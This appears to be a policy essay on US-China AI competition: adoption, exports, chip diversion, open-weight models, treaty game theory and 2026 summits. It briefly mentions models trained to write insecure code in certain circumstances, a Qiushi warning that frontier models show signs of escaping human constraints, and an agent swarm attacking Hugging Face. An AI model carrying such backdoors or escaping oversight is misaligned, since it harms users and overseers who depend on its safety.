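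China has about five times as many robots as the United States, but fewer per worker. It has roughly 100 million factory workers and about 200 robots per 10,000 of them, while the United States has about 13 million workers and 300 robots per 10,000. Many industrial robots also repeat a fixed program and contain little AI. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, summarized in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), is a better guide to where China is strong. American developers cluster in software, health care, research and cybersecurity, while Chinese developers are more common in robotics, driverless cars, manufacturing and energy. The study counts companies that make AI, though, so it doesn't show how many factories use it.

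Government use is even harder to compare. Chinese local governments and state-owned firms rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in 2025, but within months Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, described the results as "shallow, narrow, and slow". American agencies publish lists of their AI projects, but a staff chatbot and a system that reads medical scans each count as one project. As for the armed forces, Kahl and Mitre think China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage. But the Chinese military's procurement documents show only what its units asked for, and outsiders can't count what they use.

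The United States therefore seems to match or lead China in using AI in offices, while China probably leads in factories. The figures don't support general alarm that America is falling behind in adoption.

### Are China's adoption targets real?

China's government hasn't explained how it will measure the 70% "penetration rate" that AI Plus sets for 2027, as the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out. Official figures for adoption so far are hard to reconcile.

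In December 2026 China's planning agency put AI penetration in "key industries" above 80% (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). The industry ministry's figure for the first half of the year was just over 30% of larger manufacturers (Xinhua, *Economic Watch*, 2026), defined as those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million (Xinhua, *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인*, 2026). Both figures could be accurate if key industries include banking and telecommunications, or if the planning agency counts companies that use AI only minimally, such as for one chatbot in the accounts department.

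The planning agency has also cited data from the research firm IDC in which AI penetration in industry rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a year. Factories rarely change that fast, and as the European surveys show, a looser definition could produce a fivefold rise without any factory changing.

Sheehan argues in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the exact targets matter less than the effort that follows when Beijing announces a priority. Officials, companies and investors do whatever they can to advance it, hoping for promotions and subsidies. Much of the money is wasted, but the campaign can still succeed if the technology has enough uses. Sheehan believes this approach worked for China's 2015 internet campaign and its 2017 AI plan.

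He is less sure about AI Plus. Government revenue has fallen from about 25% of China's economy in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, partly because local governments sell less land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Putting AI into a factory's production process is also much harder than getting a restaurant to take orders through an app. The cities with the most AI companies still have money, though, and once they work out how to use AI profitably, private firms elsewhere could copy them.

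More recent evidence suggests that adoption is growing but hasn't changed companies much. In a Deloitte survey of 205 executives in China, the share whose companies had put AI into production rose from 56% to 64% in a year, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*. According to a December *China Focus* report by Xinhua (2026), 47.8% of Chinese professionals use AI every day, up from 31.5%. That survey came partly from an online recruitment platform, whose users may be keener on AI than most workers.

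Some plans set numerical targets. Beijing wants 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 key uses of AI in manufacturing by 2027, according to China Daily's *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech*. The government will very likely meet these targets, because it can choose what counts as a dataset or a use. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati suggests output per worker in each industry as a better test.

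### Does using AI produce more?

Software is the best place to look, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. But the firm's target was for activity, so meeting it doesn't show that customers got twice as much.

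Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026).

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind each release, and that the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the work per release falls to

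0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, and the same team can put out 30% more releases. The 36% is simply the share that fits the researchers' result. On these numbers, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. To get more, companies would have to reorganize that work or use AI that can do it too.

Chinese companies seem to have a similar problem. In the Deloitte survey, 49% of executives said returns on AI had fallen short of what they expected. They mostly hoped for returns of 10% to 25%, but returns were more often below 10%. Deloitte's Pascal Hua thinks many firms have added AI without changing their old processes. The survey is weak evidence about actual returns, since 60% of the companies had no systematic way to measure them.

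So Washington shouldn't judge adoption by counting users, robots or lines of code. AI may still raise output a lot eventually, since computers took decades to show up in productivity figures.

### Do adoption and the frontier compete for resources?

Putting adoption first would take very little public money away from frontier work, because private companies pay for most of it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 200 times what the federal government spent on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025.

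Chips and electricity are scarcer. A chip that is training a new model can't also serve customers, and prices mostly determine who gets it. A government crash program for AGI would change that. The "DX" rating that the USCC proposed in 2024, for example, would have sent AI supplies to the program ahead of hospitals and factories.

The other real conflict is over people, because a government that tries to protect frontier secrets by keeping out foreign students also loses many of the engineers needed for adoption. Labs and organizations adopting AI seldom compete for the same hires, since labs recruit a small number of elite researchers and adoption requires a large number of competent engineers.

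People who favor the frontier reply that better models drive adoption. They are partly right, since few companies would hand a day's work to an agent that fails half the time. But China's models are about half a year behind, and Chinese companies seem to use AI about as much as American ones, so the latest six months of progress can't matter that much. Price matters too, and China Innovation Watch estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run as GPT-5.4. If automating a task saves a company 50 cents, it won't pay a dollar for the better model, but it will pay four cents for the cheaper one if that model can do the job.

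The reply gets much stronger if future models can handle the integration themselves. An agent that could learn a company's old software, redesign its processes and check its own work would remove much of the friction that Ding and Sheehan describe. Someone who expects such agents within two years should put less money into slow training programs and more into power supply and rules for using agents safely. But that expectation would not justify government efforts to speed up frontier work that private companies already fund.

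A successful adoption policy could also speed up frontier work, including the dangerous kind, because customers' payments help cover the cost of the next model. The United States could put adoption first and still end up racing. Anyone who supports adoption partly as a safer alternative to racing should also want limits on the riskiest research.

### What an adoption policy would contain

Kyle Chan gave Congress a list of recommendations in April, which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He would keep export controls but use them selectively, and put most of the effort into three gaps at home:

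- **Energy:** faster permits, more staff and money to connect new power plants to the grid, and more transformers and high-voltage equipment.
- **Open models:** financial or other incentives for American labs to release strong open-weight models.
- **Research:** large-scale compute for universities and other noncommercial researchers.

He also wants common safety protocols with China where the two countries' interests overlap.

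Chan concludes that the winner will be whoever best turns AI into broad economic and social gains. His list only partly fits that conclusion. Cheap open models would help businesses directly, but energy and research compute help frontier labs at least as much. He also leaves adoption itself largely to private companies, so an adoption policy would need more than his list includes.

Energy does belong on any list. Chan cites a forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, or an average of 49 gigawatts. China added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. Most of that was solar and wind, which often stand idle, but even at a fifth of full output the new capacity would supply 108 gigawatts, over twice what American data centers would need.

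Training has to reach both future engineers and workers who lose their jobs to automation. Ding would increase the supply of engineers, and considers the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 a good start if the government fully carries them out. Kahl and Mitre are more concerned with displaced workers, and propose retraining and better unemployment benefits. Helping these workers also matters for adoption, because voters who expect to lose from AI will try to stop it.

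The US government could use procurement to do some of what China does at its more than 30 national bases, where companies test AI in real settings and turn what works into standards. An agency that bought AI to process benefit claims could pay the vendor according to how quickly and accurately the AI handled them, then publish the results for other agencies and firms. Technical standards would help small companies most, since they can't afford to test every product or build custom links between systems. Companies also need clear legal rules. In China, 51.3% of firms have vague rules or none on who owns what AI produces.

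In manufacturing, Kahl and Mitre propose tax credits and grants for AI and robotics. Washington should tie them to results, because paying for each robot would mainly encourage factories to buy robots, whether or not they use them well. Getting a robot to work in a particular factory is harder than buying one. The Chinese company JAKA Robotics says that its robot initially took 105 seconds to empty a bin at a headlight factory and 28 seconds after on-site adjustments, and that the time needed to set up a new use fell from 12 months to 57 days. These are the seller's own figures, but an American program could ask every factory it helps for the same measurements.

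The armed forces need something similar. Kahl and Mitre want national security agencies to get new models earlier and to work with AI companies to develop uses for them. Faster approval of models for classified work would also help, but testing would still have to catch models that fail under attack. The Pentagon would also need to track how often units use the approved tools, because the tools have no effect if they go unused.

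## Should the United States compete harder to supply AI to other countries?

If China mainly wants people to use its AI, then much of its competition with the United States is for foreign customers. In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, AI exports become the main contest when AI stays bounded, rivals copy quickly and China is not racing. If superintelligence were close and hard to copy, it would matter far less whose AI those customers used.

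But foreign use of Chinese AI doesn't always hurt the United States. A clinic that translates leaflets with a free Chinese model, for example, does Americans no harm. How hard Washington should compete depends on what a supplier gains from foreign use. The benefits people usually cite are revenue, technical standards, dependence, data and political influence, and some of these are much smaller than they sound.

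### What a supplier gains

Revenue matters most to companies that sell chips and cloud services. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) puts the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $11.25. A company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own machines usually pays Moonshot nothing, but it still has to pay for computing, and outside China it will probably use American-designed chips. OpenAI can therefore lose business to a free Chinese model while Nvidia gains some of that business.

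The case about standards, made in the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, is that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI also adopts American rules for privacy and security, and that this choice becomes nearly impossible to reverse. Difficulty in switching is plausible for a hospital's record system. It is also plausible for chips, because programs written for Nvidia's software need a lot of work before they run on Huawei's. It is much less plausible for AI models. DeepSeek accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI, so a programmer can often replace one with the other by changing a few lines of code.

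Access to users' data depends on where the model runs. A ministry that uses DeepSeek's app sends its questions to servers in China, but if it runs the same model on its own machines, its data can stay there. A downloaded model can still be a security risk, because its developer could have trained it to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and nobody can reliably find such a flaw by inspecting the weights. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Daniel Remler's report *Red Lines* argues that Washington should measure the risks of Chinese models in absolute terms instead of asking who is ahead in a race. That advice holds whether or not China is pursuing AGI.

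Political influence is the hardest gain to assess. Chinese models tend to follow the Communist Party's line on subjects such as Taiwan, which could sway students and journalists who rely on them. Customers with the weights can retrain a model to remove this slant, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but most won't. The supplying country may also earn goodwill, and governments that depend on its AI may hesitate to oppose it.

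### Does a downloaded model create dependence?

One way to measure dependence is to ask what would happen if the supplier cut the customer off.

| What the customer relies on | What happens after a cutoff |
|---|---|
| A model on the supplier's servers | Work stops at once |
| Chips in the customer's own data center | They run for years, but without repairs, software updates or replacements |
| A company that installs and maintains the system | It works until something breaks or needs changing |
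| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines | It keeps working but gradually falls behind newer models |

By this test, an open-weight model creates very little dependence. Beijing can't switch off a copy of Qwen running in Jakarta, and its threat to withhold the next version is weak if the customer can change to another open-weight model. Good American and European open-weight models therefore reduce China's leverage even over users of Chinese models who never switch to them.

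Users of an open-weight model still have some reason to stay with it. Engineers get used to one family of models and build tools around it, and a company that has trained Qwen on its own records would have to repeat the work to switch. An open-weight model can also lead users to buy other products that do make them dependent. For example, if DeepSeek's models run especially well on Huawei's chips, their users have a reason to buy those chips. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to exploit this widely.

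So Washington has good reason to compete to supply data centers, cloud services and the systems that run hospitals and ministries, and less reason to worry about each download of a Chinese model.

### What China offers

China's main advantage is price, and the price gap is even wider for DeepSeek's models than for Kimi, according to Osaji. China also has a long record of building infrastructure abroad. It has helped build fiber-optic cables and data centers in Asia, Africa and Latin America through its Belt and Road Initiative, according to a news article quoted by CNAS.

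On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech aimed largely at developing countries (Xi 2026, *Full text*). Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) lists openness, including open-source sharing, as the first of his four points. Xi also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather tool that gives early warnings, as PBS reported. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which would be only ten a year for each country if 100 countries shared them equally. The weather tool may earn more goodwill, since a government can show its voters a flood warning that came in time.

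Before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, which were already on good terms with Beijing, so the list is poor evidence that China has gained new friends through AI. Beijing also published a plan to promote its open-source models overseas and to set up international AI cooperation centers, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan Dawn Wei, 2026).

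China is also moving to restrict some AI exports. Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies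 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

A government that cared only about spreading its AI would have little reason to write such rules. The draft suggests that Beijing sees its best models as strategic assets, or fears what others could do with them. Neither motive shows that China is racing to AGI, since a country can guard a technology it is developing at an ordinary pace. But the draft is some evidence against the simple view that China gives all its AI away.

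The rules could also make foreign customers more dependent on China. They could still use a restricted model on Chinese servers without a license, but installing it abroad would require one. Beijing could cut off access to the servers and obtain customers' data. If Beijing adopted the rules and applied them strictly, China's best models would reach the world mainly through these servers, which would give it the most leverage. American policymakers should therefore pay more attention to which models Beijing lets developers release than to how often people download the old ones.

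### How much do people abroad use Chinese AI?

*Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance*, a report on the speech in Botswana's Daily News, puts downloads of China's open-source models at more than 10 billion, the largest figure in circulation. That is more than the world's population, so it clearly isn't a count of users. A company's servers may download the same model again each time they start up, and some people download a model, try it once and delete it. The total also doesn't separate foreign downloads from Chinese ones.

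Osaji cites an industry estimate that up to 80% of developers who use open-weight tools build on Chinese models. The estimate leaves out developers who use only closed models such as Claude or GPT. If a quarter of all developers used open-weight tools, at most 20% of all developers would be building on Chinese open-weight models.

Tan reports that China's semiconductor exports were worth 122% more in June than a year earlier, and its computing equipment exports 53% more. These trade figures measure money, but the categories include far more than AI hardware, and rising prices may account for some of the growth.

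The most useful data would show who uses Chinese models in each country, and how much. Outsiders can't measure this well because running a model on a private machine leaves no public record. The available data support the claim that Chinese models are very popular among developers who want open weights, but they don't show that foreign governments or major industries depend on those models.

### What the United States has delivered

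The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the full range of American AI to willing countries, and warned that those countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. It also called for the United States to have leading open-weight models. On the same day, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. Through the program, consortia of companies each offer a "full-stack" package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. The Institute for Progress (IFP) sees an opportunity in the program because the government has diplomatic and regulatory tools that companies lack.

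*Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (Axios, 2026) described delays and confusion before the program opened for applications in April. By July the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected, but officials warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). On November 16, almost 16 months after the order, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. Only 19 companies anchor them, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026).

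Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that the listed consortia get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. (The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package. So far the program has mostly produced a catalog, and being listed does not mean a consortium has made a sale.

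The largest recent sale came through direct negotiation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Two-thirds will go to data centers operated by American companies, and the rest will go to Qatar's national AI company. The deal is worth tens of billions of dollars and includes security requirements. But Qatar is rich and hosts a large American air base, so it was never likely to turn to Huawei. And while chips are scarce, those sent to Qatar can't go to other buyers.

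Pax Silica, a group of countries Washington convened in December 2025, aims more to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy than to sell AI. It grew from seven members to 25 by August 2026, and 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank. In November ten governments signed a further declaration and proposed five working groups. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of it. Even the full amount would be about 0.04% of what four American companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

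Development finance could support more projects with less government money, because a loan guarantee costs the government money only if the borrower defaults. If a $100 million data center loan has a 10% chance of default, and a default would lose half the money, a full guarantee costs $5 million on average. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* argues that American lenders should accept more risk, and that the export packages should include telecom equipment, where Huawei is strong.

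American companies are also starting to compete on price. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1 and presented it as an alternative to Chinese ones. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Ergo gives customers an alternative to depending on Chinese models, but it may not yet be good enough to make them switch.

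### Which deals deserve help?

CNAS (2025) advised the government to concentrate on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American interests warrant. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) propose a stricter test. A deal should have a serious customer in a contested country and a use that would be hard to switch away from later. They criticize the program for leaving these choices to whichever companies apply.

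Suppose government help would raise the chance of a Gulf data center from 90% to 95%, and the chance of an Indonesian bank adopting American AI from 10% to 40%. If the two deals matter equally, helping with the bank deal achieves six times as much, even though that deal will probably still fail. But an official who wants a high success rate will choose the data center.

Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that the deals that need government help are also the most likely to become expensive projects of little use, and that contested countries most want to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. In many of these countries, visible American involvement may put buyers off. They suggest that officials find out what a foreign buyer needs, publish it, and let the buyer choose among competing American bids. This seems better than offering a fixed package, because a telephone company in Brazil,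 for example, is unlikely to want everything in a package designed before anyone asked what it needed.

### Selling chips without losing track of them

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) explained in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that the Biden administration used the rule to try to balance control of chips, promotion of American products and leverage in negotiations. The Trump administration faces the same problem. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on November 15. The next day, Commerce announced both the 33 export consortia and the new license requirement for Singapore, Indonesia and three other countries where it considers chips unusually likely to be diverted.

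There is reason to worry that chips sold to other countries will be diverted to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under investigation over chips that may have gone to China. At $35,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy about 340,000 chips. If a quarter of those chips reached China, they would provide at least as much computing power as Huawei's site at Horinger.

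An ordinary leak would be much smaller. If Indonesia bought 100,000 chips and 5% were smuggled to China, China would gain 5,000 chips, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the compute it had at the end of 2025. That might help the PLA but would do very little for an AGI project. If China isn't racing, Washington can tolerate leaks of that size for the sake of an important market, as long as it inspects data centers often enough to catch another case like Megaspeed. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* argues for pairing the two policies.

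The November rule exempts American companies that meet the reporting requirements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An Indonesian bank can therefore easily rent computing from Microsoft in Indonesia, while an Indonesian company that wants to own the chips needs a license. This makes smuggling harder, but it also pushes customers toward renting from American suppliers, who could cut them off.

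### Open models, closed doors

Releasing American open-weight models has its own danger, because anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. American companies could release tested models no stronger than the best Chinese open-weight ones without adding much danger, since criminals could already use the Chinese models. But if China, under the October rules, stops releasing its strongest models, a new American release might give criminals an ability they didn't have.

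Customers like open weights partly because no government can withdraw them. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models. It eased the limits on Fable after the company added safeguards, but in mid-July only selected American organizations could use Mythos, according to Tan. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, defended the curbs as brief and designed to keep infrastructure safe.

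The security concern was reasonable, since a model that is very good at hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a foreign hospital that had built its software on Fable would have had to find a replacement immediately. The Washington Examiner considers it an advantage that American vendors answer to US law, but in June it was a disadvantage for foreign customers. In his speech a month later, Xi criticized American curbs on sharing technology.

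Washington could reduce the damage by setting limits before a model goes on sale and by promising that foreign customers can keep using older models for, say, a year after any new restriction. It could also block hacking requests from all users, which is closer to how it ended up treating Fable, instead of cutting off foreign users entirely. Such promises would matter more now that China's draft rules have made Chinese suppliers look less dependable too.

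### How to tell whether it is working

Counts of consortia, signatures and licensed chips are the easiest to collect, but they don't show that the policy has changed anyone's choice. Comparing rejected applicants with accepted ones could be more informative. Commerce had not selected 45 of the 78 applications by late November. If it rejects some of them, it could compare those applicants' foreign sales over the next two years with those of the consortia it barely accepted. If both groups sell about as much, the program is probably helping companies make sales they would have made anyway.

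Officials should also record whether each buyer had a serious Chinese offer, and check two years later whether the system is still running without a subsidy. They also need to know what share of the chips inspectors can physically find. Keeping track of chips is as much the program's job as winning contracts, so losing track of a tenth of them would be a failure even if the program won contracts in Brazil and Indonesia.

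Global market share is a poor target for the United States if China is not racing to build AGI. The United States mainly needs other countries to be able to refuse Beijing's demands without their hospitals or banks breaking down. A country that runs Qwen on its own machines, keeps its data at home and could switch to Ergo within a month already meets that standard, even if it never buys anything American.

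## Does it make agreement with China easier?

If China isn't racing to AGI, it should find it easy to promise not to, whether it doesn't want to race or just can't yet. Washington would therefore find such a promise hard to interpret. The terms an agreement would need, and its value to the United States, depend on why China is holding back.

### Three games

Suppose each country either races or holds back. That gives four outcomes, which each government ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only an order, so a 4 isn't twice as good as a 2. Assume the best outcome for the United States is that both countries hold back, and the worst is that it holds back while China races. The last three columns give possible rankings for China.

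| Outcome | United States | China, if uninterested | China, if conditional | China, if constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only China races | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An uninterested China sees racing as a waste of money and chips. It prefers to hold back whether the United States holds back (4 against 2) or races (3 against 1). If Washington knew this, it would hold back too. China would hold back without a treaty, so a treaty would mainly reassure Washington, which can't see China's ranking of these outcomes and might otherwise race out of mistaken fear.

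A conditional China holds back if the United States holds back (4 against 3) and races if the United States races (2 against 1). The two countries can therefore settle into mutual restraint or into a race that both like less, depending on whether their promises to hold back are credible. Verbal promises alone aren't credible. Even a China that expected the United States to race and meant to race too would want the United States to hold back, because it prefers racing alone (3) to racing against a rival (2). So it would promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, and so would the United States. Each government would have to do something that the other could see and that would be hard to reverse, such as passing a law that requires a license for the largest training runs.

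A constrained China would race whatever the United States did, but it doesn't have the chips. It would sign a treaty today, since it gives up nothing by signing, and break it once it had enough chips. Washington would expect this and race as well, which leaves both countries with a 2 when they could have had a 4 and a 3. Verification decides everything in this case. Suppose for a moment that the numbers measure real value, that inspectors catch cheating with probability d, and that the United States starts racing if they do. Cheating is then worth

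2 × d + 4 × (1 − d)

to China, which is less than the 3 it gets from keeping the treaty if d is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, d would have to be above 87.5%. The more decisive Beijing thinks AGI would be, the better the inspectors have to be.

The history of biological weapons shows the danger of treaties without inspections. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. For years, the two countries appeared about equally restrained, judging by their official commitments.

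All three rankings are compatible with a China that isn't racing today. The conditional ranking fits least well, because American companies are already racing one another, and a China that races whenever America does should have started by now. It still fits if Beijing doesn't count competition between companies as a national race, or doubts that AGI is close enough to matter. Beijing has refused most of the H200 chips it could have imported, which is evidence against the constrained ranking, though not decisive.

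Chinese writing on the subject doesn't settle the question. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) complained in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a companion to the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. Yang also thought China was too used to following other countries' breakthroughs and wanted it to lead. These remarks seem to describe a constrained country. But Yang hoped the shortage would stop China from copying the Western habit of piling up compute, and expected competition to move toward practical uses, where China is strong. Someone who was only waiting for chips would probably not write that.

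A fast follower has a different ranking from all of these. It might prefer an American race to mutual restraint, because a race gives it more to copy. It would hold back even without a treaty, and wouldn't much want one that slowed American labs.

The table also assumes, generously, that the United States prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. In September President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). If he meant it, he has the opposite preference, and the 4 and the 3 in the American column should be swapped. The United States then races whatever China does. An uninterested China has no threat to make and little to offer, while a conditional China races in reply. Inspectors would have to check American restraint at least as carefully as Chinese restraint.

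### What the two governments said in 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. China's official list of eight results, published by the state broadcaster CCTV, puts AI seventh. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two AI items in English.

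The American account matches on the incident channel, which both governments announced, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CBS found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" and that Trump said he would leave AI regulation unchanged.

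The two governments gave slightly different accounts even of what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's switch to the term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference is small, but an incident channel needs both sides to agree on what counts as an incident.

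Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so the two leaders may not have discussed AI far more capable than people. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, noted that Trump gave no details of the guardrails, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

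Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Udinmwen (2026) added that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

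Bessent's sentence contains two promises, one broader than the other. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. If these guns come to rely on AI, the broader promise would forbid them from firing automatically, while the narrower one would probably allow it. Negotiators would have to choose one promise before anyone could check compliance.

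So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and they may also have agreed on a principle for military AI. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. China could have agreed to all of it under any of the three rankings, so the talks provide very little evidence about which ranking is right.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, published an article on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major risks to human survival. American researchers have said such things for years, but it is striking to read them in *Qiushi*.

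It is debatable how much weight the passage deserves. It is one sentence in a long article, it qualifies each prediction with "might", and it comes after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and military accidents. The article gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan. It quotes Xi's July speech on AI at length but doesn't attribute the warning about survival to him. Qing Yuan's practical proposals are also modest for someone who thinks humanity is in danger. Qing Yuan wants cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

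On the other hand, *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on November 27 with the sentence intact, so its editors evidently stood by it. The passage also contrasts with Yang's June essay, which treated panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding and insisted that AI was a tool without a will of its own. But the journal had invited Yang and two other scholars to offer their views for readers' reference, so the difference may come from who wrote each piece, not from a change in the Party line.

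Party editors probably now consider loss of control a respectable worry, though that falls well short of a policy. It could still matter for the games. A constrained China ranks racing alone first and mutual restraint second. A Chinese leader who came to believe that an AGI project might escape its makers could easily swap those two, which would turn the constrained column into the conditional one and give promises a chance of holding. American officials who want an agreement should therefore care whether Chinese leaders share the fear. Showing Chinese scientists evidence of dangerous behavior in American models might do more for a treaty than another round of drafting.

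### Subjects that suit agreement

Agreement is easiest on subjects where each government benefits from keeping its promise even if the other cheats. Experts from both countries already discuss several of them in unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, lists loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building measures among the topics.

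Incident warnings are the most natural place to start, since the governments have already agreed to a channel. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate American operation, and Washington would want to say quickly that it was an accident. Each side can check the other's honesty by comparing the warnings it receives with the attacks its own network defenders see. If the defenders trace 20 incidents to the other country in a year, and that country gave warning of 15 of them, their government knows roughly how well the channel works. This check would not detect accidents that never left a lab.

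A channel also works only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Regular test calls and a shared reporting form would help. According to Qing Yuan, several flaws in widely used open-source models did damage in dozens of countries during 2026, and incompatible reporting rules delayed the response.

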